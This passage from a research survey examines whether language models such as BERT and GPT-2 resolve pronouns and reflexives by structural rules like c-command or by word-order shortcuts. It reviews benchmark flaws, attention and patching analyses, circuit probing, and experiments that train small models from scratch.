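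The technician task resembles entity-attribute binding. The text pairs each person with a pronoun, as other texts pair people with countries, and the model has to retrieve the technician's pronoun. It can find the word "they" near "technician" without deciding whom a given "they" refers to.

A test of interpretation needs a pronoun that fits two people and a later question that depends on which one it refers to. For example:

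- "Tom is from Rome and Bill is from Oslo. Tom apologized to Bill because he had lost the keys. The person who lost the keys is from"
- "Tom is from Rome and Bill is from Oslo. Tom scolded Bill because he had lost the keys. The person who lost the keys is from"

The likely answer is Rome for the first text and Oslo for the second, although "he" and both names stay the same. Researchers could patch the activation at "he", and then at each later word, from the second text into the first. If the answer changed to "Oslo", the activation would have to carry more than the pronoun's gender and number. That extra information might only be whether someone apologized or scolded, so the source texts would also need other verbs, more people and different orders of mention. Researchers could also block attention from "he" to "Tom" to test whether the model links them at the pronoun or only when it reads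 the question.

*Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding* (2023) examined Winograd sentences, in which one context word determines the antecedent of an ambiguous pronoun. It used interventions to identify a relatively small circuit of attention heads that carry information from the context word and guide which noun phrase the pronoun attends to. But the models saw a mask in place of the pronoun, so the study did not test ordinary pronouns in running text.

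In translation, the source text supplies the pronoun, but the model's answer is still a choice of form. English "it" can become "er", "sie" or "es" in German, depending on the gender of the German word for its antecedent. Mąka, Semerci and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Attention Heads for Pronoun Disambiguation in Context-aware Machine Translation Models*, changed the attention scores of heads in models that translate from English into German and French. Some heads attended to the relevant words without influencing the translation. Others would have helped if they had attended more strongly, and fine-tuning the most promising ones raised accuracy by up to 5 percentage points. The Qwen head in which "her" attends to "Mary" therefore may not affect that model's answer.

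*Using LMs to Model the Effects of Context and Coreference* (2026) edits the text instead of the activations. It tests whether a model's surprisal, or how unexpected the model finds each word, predicts how long people take to read that word. One version of the text replaces mentions with pronouns that can't be clearly linked to other mentions of the same entity. A comparison version makes similar changes but keeps the links clear. If coreference helps the model predict reading times, its predictions should get worse only in the first version. That result would show that the links affect the model's expectations, but not where in the model they are represented.

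Pronoun preferences differ between languages, which allows another test. In "The pilot saw the engineer before he went home", English readers tend to take "he" as the pilot, while French readers of the equivalent sentence prefer the engineer. Schulz uses this contrast in *(Where) do LLMs learn cross-linguistic pronoun biases?* to study where in a transformer's layers such preferences arise. The pilot is both the subject and the first person mentioned in each language, so a fixed preference for subjects or for first mentions could not produce both patterns. The pronoun also fits both nouns, so its form does not identify the antecedent.

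## Do reflexives pick out the structurally correct antecedent or the nearest noun?

An English reader can take "he" as the pilot, the engineer or someone else without breaking any rule of grammar. Reflexives allow less choice. In "The man who the woman dislikes hurt himself", the antecedent can only be the man:

    [S [NP the man [who the woman dislikes]] [VP hurt himself]]

In "The man who the woman dislikes hurt himself", "the woman" is closer to the reflexive but does not c-command it, because it is inside the relative clause. The whole phrase "the man who the woman dislikes" does c-command it and is the only antecedent the grammar allows, so the reflexive must be "himself". If a model given the sentence up to "hurt" assigns "herself" a higher probability than "himself", the nearer noun has probably caused the error. Plain pronouns can't be tested this way, because "hurt her" would also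 be grammatical.

But the man is also the first person mentioned, so a model could get this sentence right by always choosing the first noun. Other sentences reveal whether a model uses that rule. The table shows which noun each rule would select.

| Beginning of the sentence | First noun | Nearest noun | Subject of "hurt" | Correct reflexive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man who the woman dislikes hurt | man | woman | man | himself |
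| The man said that the woman hurt | man | woman | woman | herself |
| The man's sister hurt | man | sister | sister | herself |
| The man said that the sister of the king hurt | man | king | sister | herself |

Both word-order rules fail in the last row. But the subject of "hurt" c-commands the reflexive in every row, so a model that matches each reflexive to the subject of its verb would do as well on these sentences as one that computes c-command.

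### What models predict

In 2018, the leading language models were recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and carry a running state forward. Futrell, Wilcox and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs as psycholinguistic subjects*, tested two of them using 30 occupations with strong gender stereotypes. They measured the surprisal of the reflexive, −log₂ of its probability given the preceding words. In simple sentences such as "The hairdresser washed herself", only one network reliably followed the stereotypes, so they used that network for the harder test:

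- "The lumberjack who is related to the soldier cut himself."
- "The lumberjack who is related to the hairdresser cut himself."
- The same two sentences with "herself".

When the noun in the relative clause did not match the reflexive, a matching subject lowered the surprisal of the reflexive, so the network was not simply using the nearest noun. But when the subject did not match, as in the sentences with "herself", the word "hairdresser" in the relative clause lowered the surprisal by just as much. Neither c-command nor subject role predicts this, because both rules would ignore that noun. The result fits a network that links the reflexive to any earlier noun of the right gender. Futrell and colleagues contrast this result with reading experiments in which people did not consider antecedents outside the binding domain.

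Davis's results for Principle B also differ from human reading. In "Mike thought Kevin hated him", the principle bars "Kevin" as the antecedent of "him". Human readers seem to ignore such names, but the name affected the probability the models gave "him". The models could have learned to give "him" a lower probability after a male subject of the same verb, which requires the subject's role and gender but not a general notion of c-command.

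GPT-2 later scored 100% on a test named after c-command, one of seven sets on Principle A in the BLiMP benchmark. BLiMP has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs each, and a model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one.

Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, found that a model doesn't need c-command to choose the right antecedent in this set. The benchmark's developers generated the sentences from templates. Every sentence begins with a noun, sometimes after a word such as "the" or "many", and ends with the reflexive. The first noun is always the antecedent, so a model that matched the reflexive to the first noun would score 100%.

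Some of the other sets are even easier to solve without identifying the antecedent. In "Principle A, case 2", a model could choose almost perfectly by checking whether the word after the reflexive ends in "-ing". It would miss only 13 pairs, in which the sentence labeled grammatical is identical to the ungrammatical one ("Leslie imagined herself skated around the hospital"). Zorro, a similar benchmark for models trained on child-like data, has the same fault, since only the grammatical sentences in its Principle A set contain the letters "ing".

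As Kodner and colleagues acknowledge, a model does not necessarily use a shortcut just because one is available. GPT-2 might have scored 100% by identifying which noun is the subject. But the score does not show whether it did this or used the shortcut, and a high score from a newer model on the same sentences would not help.

Kimura, Oseki and Sugawara report more recent scores in *言語モデルにおける統語的長距離依存関係の内部操作*, a paper on the internal operations behind long-distance dependencies. It appeared in March 2026 without peer review. It tests three sizes of GPT-2, which dates from 2019, so its scores are weak evidence about current systems.

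The researchers used 300 examples for each of four dependencies. For reflexives, a typical sentence was "The man who the woman predominantly dislikes admired himself". They compared the model's raw score for "himself" after the original opening words and after an altered version that makes "himself" ungrammatical. A positive difference means the model scored "himself" higher where it is grammatical.

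| Dependency | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive and its antecedent | −1.07 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| "Any" and a negative word | 0.01 | 0.22 | −0.69 |
| Question ("Which man did the woman...") | 2.79 | 2.56 | 2.44 |
| Cleft ("It is the man that the woman...") | 3.04 | 2.70 | 2.87 |

GPT-2 small assigned "himself" a lower probability after the grammatical beginning than after the altered one. The meaning of this result depends on how the researchers altered the sentences, which the paper describes inconsistently. They describe swapping the two nouns, which would give "The woman who the man dislikes admired", but their printed example changes only the first noun, giving "The woman who the woman predominantly dislikes admired".

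If the nouns changed places, a model that used the nearest noun would get a negative score, as GPT-2 small did. The larger models' positive scores would then mean that the correct antecedent influenced them more than the distractor did. If only the first noun changed, the positive scores would be weaker evidence, because the altered sentence would contain no man and any mention of a man could make "himself" more likely. GPT-2 small's negative score would then be hard to explain by any of the rules considered so far.

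### How a reflexive's attention is divided

A model such as BERT reads the whole sentence, including the reflexive, so researchers can examine how it interprets the word instead of which word it would produce. Lin, Tan and Frank (2019), in *Open Sesame*, measured how BERT-base divides its attention from a reflexive among the possible antecedents. For each layer, they averaged the attention over all 12 heads and computed a confusion score:

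    A(x) = average attention from the reflexive to noun phrase x
    confusion = −log₂ [ A(correct antecedent) / sum of A(x) over all candidates ]

The score is 0 if all the attention to the candidates goes to the correct antecedent, 1 if half of it does, and 2 if a quarter does. Attention to other words doesn't count. A model that attended equally to all candidates would score 1 with two candidates and about 1.58 with three.

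The table gives the average scores over all layers for eight kinds of sentence, with 10,000 examples of each. The last column converts the average score back into a share of the attention. The correct antecedent is always taken to be "the lord".

| Example | Confusion | Share for "the lord" |
|---|---|---|
| The lord could comfort the wizard by himself | 1.01 | 50% |
| The lord could comfort the witch by himself | 0.92 | 53% |
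| The lord that can hurt the prince could comfort himself | 0.99 | 50% |
| The lord that can hurt the princess could comfort himself | 0.89 | 54% |
| The lord that can hurt the prince could comfort the wizard by himself | 1.57 | 34% |
| The lord that can hurt the princess could comfort the wizard by himself | 1.52 | 35% |
| The lord that can hurt the prince could comfort the witch by himself | 1.49 | 36% |
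| The lord that can hurt the princess could comfort the witch by himself | 1.39 | 38% |

In the three sentences that mention the wizard, he is also a possible antecedent, so a reader could reasonably hesitate. In the other five, only the lord is possible, and a model that followed the grammar perfectly would score 0. BERT's attention was instead split almost evenly.

Adding "the prince" to the sentence about the witch raised the score from 0.92 to 1.49, although a noun in the relative clause should make no difference because it does not c-command the reflexive. This increase of 0.57 is almost exactly what we would get by adding a third candidate and dividing the attention equally.

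Lin and colleagues nevertheless found small effects of both gender and structure. In a regression on the scores, a matching object noun such as "the wizard" added 0.60, and one of the wrong gender added 0.50. For nouns in the relative clause, the figures were 0.57 and 0.49. Matching gender therefore added about 0.1, while a noun in the object position, which the grammar allows, added only 0.01 to 0.03 more than one in the relative clause, which it bars.

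They conclude that BERT tends to prefer the correct noun but lacks the sharp sensitivity to structure that people show with reflexives. Even the small structural effect has a simpler explanation. In the example sentences, "wizard" comes right before "by himself", while "could comfort" comes between "prince" and "himself". If attention falls with distance, "wizard" will receive more of it whether or not the model represents c-command. The slight preference for "lord" is also ambiguous, because "lord" is always both the subject and the first noun.

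The scores improved in later layers. For the sentence with only the prince as a distractor, the regression implies that the lord's share rose from roughly 44% in the first layer to 55% in the last. But averaging over the heads may hide a stronger preference, since one head could select the right noun almost perfectly while the other 11 did something unrelated to reflexives. Clark and colleagues found a coreference head in the same model, which shows that heads can differ this much.

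BERT could also represent subjects in its vectors without favoring them in its average attention. Lin and colleagues trained simple classifiers to identify the subject noun from one word's vector at a time. In all the training sentences, the subject was also the first noun, as in "the bee can sting". The test sentences separated the two:

- "The queen bee can sting."
- "The queen's bee can sting."

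The classifiers for BERT-base became almost perfect in later layers on compounds like "queen bee" but performed poorly on possessives. The classifiers for BERT-large performed poorly on both. Lin and colleagues suggest that BERT may treat "'s" as a contraction of "is", which would make "queen" look like a subject.

In a sentence such as "The man's sister hurt herself", a model that used the same representation to find the antecedent might select the man. But the classifiers' failure does not prove that BERT lacks the right information. They could have relied on either subjecthood or position in the training sentences, and they may have learned position.

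### A subnetwork for the antecedent's number

Attention weights alone cannot show that a model uses a noun to choose the reflexive. Lepori and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 with circuit probing, the method that had correctly rejected b² in their arithmetic experiment. Here the variable was the grammatical number of the reflexive's antecedent. They worked on one attention or MLP block at a time:

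1. Take sentence beginnings that stop just before the reflexive, and label each one with the number of the correct antecedent.
2. Give every neuron in the block a switch, while keeping the model's weights fixed. A neuron here means one column of a weight matrix.
3. Adjust the switches until the remaining neurons produce similar output vectors for antecedents of the same number and different ones for singular and plural antecedents. A penalty on the number of active neurons keeps the subnetwork small.
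4. Run the full model with only the selected neurons turned off, and check whether it still prefers the right reflexive.

During training, the switches start at intermediate values and gradually settle at on or off. One advantage over DAS is that the training objective does not involve "himself" or "themselves", so training does not directly optimize for an effect on the choice between them.

The training sentences contained one distractor and included relative clauses, as in "The consultants that the parents loved doubted themselves", and reported thoughts, as in "The mechanics thought the pilot hurt herself". For the final test, Lepori and colleagues used new sentences, some with one distractor and others with two, such as "The surgeon that the chefs love and the parents admire hated herself". They scored "himself" against "themselves" and "herself" against "themselves" separately.

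In GPT-2 Small, the attention block in layer 6 had the clearest effect. Turning off its selected neurons made the model substantially worse at choosing between singular and plural reflexives, with either one or two distractors. As a control, Lepori and colleagues turned off five random subnetworks of the same size, drawn from neurons outside the circuit, and the model did not get worse. In GPT-2 Medium, the corresponding block was in layer 7.

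A rule that always chose the first noun (the consultants) or the nearest noun (the pilot) would not give the right number in both kinds of sentence. This makes a rule based only on word order less likely. However, the reported accuracies combine the two kinds, and a model with a separate shortcut for each could produce the same result.

The experiment isolates only the antecedent's number, so the selected neurons might produce a plural signal with no link to "consultants". It also does not show how the model found the right noun, because a rule that used the number of the verb's subject would work on every example quoted here, and so would a rule based on c-command.

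Other results in the paper suggest when number information becomes available. In GPT-2 Small, a circuit in the first MLP block computed whether individual nouns were singular or plural in subject-verb agreement sentences, so layer 6 is too late to be where the model first computes that "consultants" is plural. For reflexives, the MLP blocks began to separate singular from plural antecedents more successfully after layer 6. MLP blocks process each position separately, so attention must have moved the antecedent's number to the verb by then.

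Linear probes, by contrast, recovered the number from early layers onward and so could not identify layer 6 as important.

Lepori and colleagues also searched for a circuit that computes the subject's number when GPT-2 chooses a verb, as in "The authors behind the assistants are". In GPT-2 Small, this circuit was in the same attention block as the reflexive circuit, but the two shared few neurons. The model could still use the same rule to find the subject in both cases, with different neurons applying it at different points in a sentence, because the agreement prompts end before the verb and the reflexive prompts end at the verb.

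The random control rules out general damage from removing that many neurons, but it doesn't establish that the selected neurons only compute number. In the arithmetic experiment, turning off the neurons selected for b² also ruined the model's answers, even though the model did not compute b². The reflexive result is stronger because the selected neurons also separated singular from plural antecedents on new examples. A further test would be to replace their singular output with a plural one and check whether "themselves" becomes the preferred answer. Lepori and colleagues explain that their method cannot yet make such replacements because researchers do not know how several circuits combine within one block.

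The CausalGym experiments do swap singular and plural, but only in sentences where the antecedent is also the first noun. Neither study separates the antecedent's role as subject from its c-command of the reflexive.

### Do the Principle A tests share attention heads?

If a model had a general mechanism for Principle A, the same components should matter across different kinds of reflexive sentence. Fekete and Bjerva (2024), in *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values*, looked for such overlap in BERT and its successor RoBERTa. Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a reward among players according to their contributions. Here the players are the 144 attention heads of each model, and the reward is accuracy:

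    value of head h = average of [accuracy(A with h) − accuracy(A)]

A stands for a set of other heads. For example, if adding one head raises accuracy from 70% to 74% in one set and from 80% to 82% in another, its average contribution across the two is 3 points. There are too many possible sets to test them all, so Fekete and Bjerva estimated the values from random samples.

They first trained a classifier on top of each model to decide which of two BLiMP sentences was grammatical, using small adapters and leaving the original weights unchanged. Then they calculated the 144 head values separately for each of BLiMP's 67 sets and grouped the sets with similar values into ten clusters.

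Most of the Principle A sets fell into one cluster. It included the c-command set and three sets that test the local domain, as in these sentences:

- Grammatical: "Gina explains Alan fires himself."
- Ungrammatical: "Alan explains Gina fires himself."

The first-noun rule that solves the c-command set gives the wrong answer here, because Alan comes first in the ungrammatical sentence, while the nearest-noun rule gives the right one. If the same heads matter in both kinds of set, they could therefore be doing something more general than either rule, such as matching the reflexive with the subject of its verb.

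But the same cluster contained a set on gender agreement, with examples such as "A girl couldn't reveal herself". This sentence has only one possible antecedent, so a model needs no structural information to prefer "herself" to "himself". The heads this set shares with the Principle A sets may just compare the gender of a noun and a reflexive. If so, they would contribute to all these tests even if other components selected the noun.

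The remaining Principle A sets were closer to questions and other sentences with displaced phrases. One set contains pairs such as "It's himself that this cashier attacked" and "It's himself that attacked this cashier". Fekete and Bjerva explain the grouping by noting that "himself" has moved from its usual place after the verb. But a classifier could also tell this pair apart by checking whether a verb comes immediately after "that".

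Training on BLiMP makes this problem worse, because with 800 pairs from each set, the classifier could have learned the accidental patterns that Kodner and colleagues describe, including the "-ing" ending. Fekete and Bjerva shuffled the pairs so that the two sentences usually differed in more than the grammatical error, but shuffling would not remove a pattern present in every correct sentence of a set.

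They also turned off the ten heads with the highest values for one set and measured accuracy on the others. In three of the six clusters tested in BERT, accuracy fell significantly more on sets in the same cluster than on sets outside it. This happened in only two of 125 random clusters. The grouping therefore reflects real differences in which heads the classifiers need, but we cannot tell from it whether those heads encode c-command, subject role, agreement or a regularity of the templates.

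### One operation or several?

Patching doesn't require training a classifier on the test sentences. 木村 and colleagues used it to compare reflexives with the other three dependencies in GPT-2 small and large. They patched individual attention heads from the original beginning into the altered one. They then measured how much the ten heads with the highest recovery attended to the main noun at the start and to the subject of the relative clause, which are "man" and "woman" in the reflexive example.

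In GPT-2 small, the selected heads attended mainly to the noun at the start of the sentence in all four sentence types. The average attention was 0.067 for reflexives and between 0.057 and 0.106 for the other three types. Attention to both nouns peaked in roughly the same layers, 3 to 7. The researchers suggest that the small model handles all four dependencies with one general operation.

They offer two possible explanations for this operation. The model could retrieve the noun that the grammar requires, much as some theories say people do, or it could attend to the first noun phrase. To separate order from structure, they added two or four adverbs and prepositional phrases, such as "in the lab", to the end of the relative clause. The attention hardly changed, so the heads were not attending a fixed number of words back. But "the man" was still the first noun phrase in every version, so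 the second explanation also fits this result.

The negative score for reflexives in GPT-2 small also makes recovery harder to interpret. Recovery is measured against the difference in scores, here −1.07, so a patch that lowers the score for "himself" by 0.5 has a recovery of about 0.47. For a typical reflexive sentence, then, a head with high recovery would make the correct word less likely. The common attention pattern may belong partly to a process that leads the small model to the wrong reflexive.

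In GPT-2 large, the selected heads attended strongly to the subject of the relative clause for reflexives and "any", with average peaks of about 0.6 and 0.5 in the middle layers. For questions and clefts, they attended little to either noun. The researchers interpret the strong attention as a way of marking a position that the grammar bars, and suggest that MLPs or the residual stream handle questions and clefts. They did not patch those components, so that suggestion is untested.

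A mechanism for c-command could produce this division. Both a reflexive and "any" must be c-commanded by an earlier phrase, and the noun in the relative clause c-commands neither. On this account, the larger model would identify that noun in order to exclude it.

However, the nearest-noun rule also predicts attention to the woman in "The man who the woman dislikes admired", and the weights do not show whether the heads raise or lower the score for "herself". The sentences with reflexives and "any" also have the same form, in which the first noun is the subject and a relative clause follows it. The questions and clefts begin with a displaced object, and the relative clause belongs to a later noun. The heads may therefore respond to the position of the relative clause and not to the type of dependency. Reflexive sentences like "The man said that the sister of the king hurt herself" would test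 this, because the barred nouns are not inside a relative clause.

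## Does training favour order or structure?

If GPT-2 matches a reflexive to the subject of its verb, the transformer design may make such rules easy to learn. Alternatively, GPT-2's 40 gigabytes of training text may have contained enough sentences in which simpler rules failed. Tests of the finished model cannot separate these explanations, so researchers train small models from scratch on text that they control:

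1. They choose two rules that agree on some sentences and disagree on others.
2. They train the model only on sentences where the rules agree.
3. They test it on sentences where the rules disagree.

In "The boy sees himself", the antecedent, "boy", is both the subject and the noun nearest to the verb. In "The boy by the king sees himself", the subject is still "boy", but the nearest noun is "king". The training sentences are equally consistent with choosing the subject and choosing the nearest noun, so testing the model on sentences like the second shows its inductive bias, meaning which rule it learns more readily.

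### Interpreting "herself" for a new name

A more basic question is whether a network can learn a general meaning for "herself" or can only memorize that it means Mary after "Mary" and Claire after "Claire". In *Sequence-to-Sequence Networks Learn the Meaning of Reflexive Anaphora*, Frank and Petty (2020) trained networks to translate sentences into formulas, such as "Mary sees herself" into SEE(MARY, MARY). They left every sentence in which "herself" refers to Alice out of training, then tested the networks on those sentences.

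They compared three recurrent designs, each with and without attention. One was the simple recurrent network (SRN), and the other two, the GRU and the LSTM, have gates that control what the network remembers. The table gives the average percentage of "Alice sees herself" sentences that each network translated correctly.

| Where Alice appeared in training | SRN | SRN, attention | GRU | GRU, attention | LSTM | LSTM, attention |
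|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere except with "herself" | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The same, without "Alice sees Alice" | 86 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Only as a subject | 3 | 94 | 98 | 60 | 23 | 100 |
| Only as an object, or in sentences like "Alice runs" | 0 | 80 | 3 | 26 | 0 | 100 |
| Only as an object | 0 | 63 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 83 |

LSTMs also stayed near 100% when only one of the 15 female names had appeared with "herself" in training, so these networks can learn to copy an antecedent they have never seen with a reflexive. But the LSTM with attention that scored 100% in the fourth row translated only 28% of sentences like "Alice sees Bob" correctly, so it had not learned to treat Alice as an ordinary subject. The reflexive sentences may have been easier because Alice was the only person in them.

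For the same reason, the experiment cannot show how a network chooses between antecedents. Frank and Petty acknowledge this and suggest testing sentences like "The student near the teacher sees herself" next.

### The subject or the nearest noun

Petty and Frank (2021), in *Transformers Generalize Linearly*, ran that test and added transformers. Their training sentences could contain a reflexive or a subject with a prepositional phrase, but not both. The test sentences had both. For "The boy by the king sees himself", the part of the formula about seeing can come out in three ways:

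- SEE(BOY, BOY) is correct.
- SEE(BOY, KING) has the right subject but uses the nearest noun as the antecedent.
- An answer that makes the king the one who sees uses the nearest noun even for the subject, which the training sentences contradict.

The transformers had three layers with four attention heads each, and the recurrent networks had one layer. Petty and Frank trained each design ten times from different random starting weights. Every design had a median score of 100% on new sentences of the type used in training. On the test sentences, transformers and GRUs overwhelmingly gave the second answer. LSTMs varied more, and those without attention did best, with a median of 65.8% correct.

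The second answer is informative because it identifies the boy as the subject of "sees". The transformers could identify the subject despite a distractor but did not use it to interpret the reflexive. A probe that finds the subject in a model's activations is therefore weak evidence about how the model handles "himself".

The correct answers are harder to interpret because "the boy" is both the first noun and the subject, so an LSTM that always chose the first noun would also count as following the structure. Sentences like "Gonzo's friend sees himself" would distinguish the two strategies, since the first noun, "Gonzo", is not the subject.

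Transformers also followed word order rather than structure in three other tasks. In one, they were trained to turn statements into questions, but the training data included no questions whose subject contained a relative clause. For "The dog that can bark will run", the question should begin with "will", the main verb's auxiliary. The transformers' median score on such questions was 0.03%, because they nearly always moved the first auxiliary, "can".

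### What changes the preference

Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, later continued training transformers long after accuracy on familiar sentence types had stopped improving, and the models eventually switched to the structural rule. Models of intermediate depth did better than very shallow or very deep ones. Petty and Frank had stopped training early, so their results do not show what their transformers would have learned with more training.

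The mix of sentences in the training data also matters. According to *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024), when the question examples fit both rules, models tend to learn the structural rule if the rest of the data contains many center-embedded sentences, in which one clause interrupts another ("The dog that the cat sees can bark"). Right-branching sentences, where the extra clause comes at the end, tend to lead to the order rule. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024), adding 10,000 examples that fit only the order rule to 100,000 that fit both rules reduced structural answers to 0%.

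Chance also affects which rule a model learns. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained 80 models in each condition on the question task. The scores formed two clusters, so models with the same design and data can learn different rules.

Another option is to change the network's design. In *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, DuSell and Cotterell (2025) gave networks a stack, a memory that returns the most recently stored item first, which suits phrases nested inside phrases. Transformers with one kind of stack generalized best, without parse trees or very large training sets.

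### Reflexives in ordinary text

Little of this work tested reflexives. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, trained GPT-2-style models on mostly transcribed speech, in amounts comparable to what young children hear. They filtered out sentences in which two or more nouns or pronouns came before a reflexive, which made up only 0.067% of the total. They estimate that the filter missed about 30 informative sentences in 1.5 million, such as "People like her don't often get themselves murdered".

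They then measured how often a model preferred the right reflexive in two kinds of sentence. In the "locality" set, the first noun is in the wrong clause, as in "The boy said that the girl likes herself". The "c-command" set adds another person inside the subject. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Locality | C-command |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million words, filtered | 61.0% | 44.6% |
| 30 million words, filtered | 71.5% | 43.7% |
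| 50 million words, filtered | 79.9% | 50.3% |
| 50 million words, unfiltered | 83.1% | 41.2% |
| 100 million words, unfiltered | 91.1% | 55.1% |
| GPT-2 | 95.6% | 59.4% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that transformers can learn structural regularities from indirect evidence. But for reflexives, their average is above chance only because of the locality set, where the nearest noun is always the antecedent.

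The c-command set uses four templates. Two resemble "The boy said that Tom's sister likes herself", where the nearest noun is again correct. The other two resemble "The girl said that the man who helped the woman likes himself", where the nearest noun is wrong. If the templates are equally common, a model that always chose the nearest noun would score 100% on locality and about 50% on c-command. The scores move toward this pattern as the training text grows. Separate results for the four templates would show whether the models are choosing the nearest noun.

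Restoring the informative sentences at their natural rate did not raise the c-command score at 50 million words. However, Yang and colleagues improved performance on reflexives at 10 million words by training attention to follow grammatical dependencies. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) found that models trained on small corpora systematically favor surface rules over structural ones.

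Models may also tie a structural rule partly to particular words, which would make it less abstract than it looks. In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) trained models on one language and then on English from which they had removed the evidence for structural agreement, such as "Dogs on the donkey play". When the first language was German, including such evidence in the German data raised English accuracy from 52.8% to 54.5%. Even when both languages were English, accuracy rose only from 56.0% to 61.5%, and the benefit vanished when the two English corpora used different token numbers for the same words.

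### Following assignments in a program

The training sentences that Petty and Frank used never contradicted the order rule. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, studied a task where rules based on order often give the wrong answer during training. The model reads a program and reports the value of one variable. A short version looks like this:

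    b = 8
    d = 2
    q = b
    e = d
    z = q
    #z:

To find z, the model has to follow the chain from z to q to b to 8 and ignore the chain from e to 2. The real programs had 17 lines, and the chains had one to four steps. The researchers trained a 12-layer transformer on 450,000 programs, and it learned in three phases:

1. For the first 800 training steps, it learned only that the answer is a number. Accuracy was about 12%.
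2. It then learned to give the number in the first line, or sometimes the second. Accuracy rose to 56%, because long chains usually start near the top.
3. After about 14,000 steps, it began to learn to follow the chains, and accuracy eventually exceeded 99.9%.

Six training runs with different starting weights went through the same phases.

To trace the final mechanism, Wu and colleagues changed the number at the start of the chain and patched activations from the changed program into the original. The patches that made the model output the new number formed a path. In the example above, the value moves from "8" to the "b" in "q = b", then to the "q" in "z = q", then to the "z" in the last line and finally to the colon. Attention heads in layers 6 to 9 carry it between lines, and one head in layer 8 handles both the second and third steps. The account is less complete for four-step programs,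 where patching traced the value only as far as the second line of the chain.

The model stores numerical values and variable names in separate subspaces. Swapping only the number subspace between programs had the predicted effect in 92.17% of cases, and swapping the name subspace did so in 87.08%. But linear probes recovered at most 31% of the values assigned to variables. As in the tests with boxes, the model seems to move the information it needs without keeping a complete record.

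The model still uses the first-line shortcut after training. When the answer is in the first line and the chain has two or more steps, the number goes straight to the final colon in an early layer. The shortcut also explains a failure on new programs. The model could follow chains of up to 13 steps if the number was not in the first two lines, but if the number was in the first line, accuracy dropped sharply for programs much shorter or longer than those in training.

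### When shared labels appear

Li and Webb studied which training conditions produce binding IDs. Their models read two pairs and a query, such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", and had to answer "tall". The real prompts used arbitrary tokens in new pairings, so a model could not memorize that Bob is tall.

To test for a label, they averaged the activation at the query over many prompts that asked about the first pair (m₁) and many that asked about the second (m₂). They then changed the activation h in a new prompt about the first pair:

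    h* = h − m₁ + m₂

The flip rate is the percentage of prompts for which exchanging m₁ and m₂ makes the model give the other attribute when asked about the second pair. The averages were computed from half of the entities and tested on the other half, so the effect could not depend on the tested names having contributed to the averages.

They ran a similar test on a pattern task, in which the model sees "fox owl fox" or "fox owl owl" and completes "cat dog" with the same pattern. Here they changed the activation at the third word. The table shows flip rates for both tasks. "Words tied to one role" fill only one role in training, such as entity but never attribute.

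| Task | What varied | Less varied data | More varied data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern | Training examples | 200: about 0% | 100,000: 100% |
| Pattern | Vocabulary | 50 words: 0% | 500 or more: close to 100% |
| Pattern | Number of rules | 2: 5% | 10: 95% |
| Pattern | Words tied to one role | All: near 0% | None: 98% |
| Pairs | Vocabulary | 5 words: 23% | Larger: at or near 100% |
| Pairs | Words tied to one role | All: 44% | None: 100% |

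Longer training could make up for a small vocabulary in the pattern task. Models trained on a small vocabulary first used word statistics, and their flip rates rose sharply much later. Network design mattered less. A network without attention, which receives all the words at once in fixed positions, also reached 100% in both tasks.

Li and Webb conclude that varied data, not the transformer design, makes these mechanisms emerge. Their results support this for prompts with two pairs in fixed positions. But a signal meaning "use the fourth word" would also produce a flip rate of 100%, so the test does not distinguish an abstract label from a position. Testing prompts with more pairs and filler between them would distinguish the two.

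### From small models to pretrained ones

These experiments suggest that a structural rule for reflexives is unlikely to come from the transformer design. If a pretrained model follows such a rule, it probably learned it from its training data. When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 directly, it chose the grammatical sentence in 99.4% of the c-command pairs. GPT-2 scored 59.4% on a different measure, based on the probability of each sentence, so comparing the two scores doesn't isolate the effect of more training or show which training texts helped.

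The preference for order in small models does not show that a large model uses the nearest noun, because pretraining includes center-embedded sentences, agreement across distractors and many other cases where order gives the wrong answer. Still, the order shortcut survived in the small models, and a pretrained model could likewise use order for easy sentences and another mechanism for hard ones. Patching only sentences like "Anna recognized herself" might then find only the shortcut.

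Li and Webb also found that the small models, like pretrained ones, have heads that infer a pattern, but they did not find the separate heads that pretrained models use to apply it. Their result on roles is hard to extend to pretrained models too. A name like "Anna" nearly always refers to an entity in ordinary text. Their experiments suggest this should make binding IDs less likely, yet the LLaMA models have them.

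## Does representing reference require c-command?

A model has to form a link between mentions, for example by choosing an antecedent for "herself", and then retain it so that it can still answer a question about that person several sentences later. C-command could be necessary for one of these tasks and useless for the other. The experiments on ordering IDs and lookbacks mostly concern retaining links, because their texts state who has what, while the reflexive experiments concern forming them, because the model has to choose between nouns.

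### Holding a link without a tree

Coreference is symmetric. If "she" refers to the same person as "the nurse", then "the nurse" refers to the same person as "she". It is also transitive: if "herself" corefers with "she", and "she" with "the nurse", then "herself" corefers with "the nurse". A relation with these properties sorts mentions into groups, one group per person, so one label per mention is enough to represent it:

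    a and b corefer  ⇔  label(a) = label(b)

In "The nurse told the king that she had hurt herself", "the nurse", "she" and "herself" could carry the label 0, and "the king" the label 1. An ordering ID would work as such a label.

C-command has neither property. Frank and Vijay-Shanker, in *Primitive C-Command*, illustrate the relation with a small tree in which A splits into B and C, and C splits into D and E:

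    [A B [C D E]]

B and C are sisters, so they c-command each other, and so do D and E. B also c-commands D and E, but neither c-commands B, so the relation is not symmetric. It is not transitive either, because C c-commands B and B c-commands D, but C contains D and so does not c-command it. One label per phrase can't reproduce this pattern, because if B and D shared a label to show that B c-commands D, the labels would also imply that D c-commands B.

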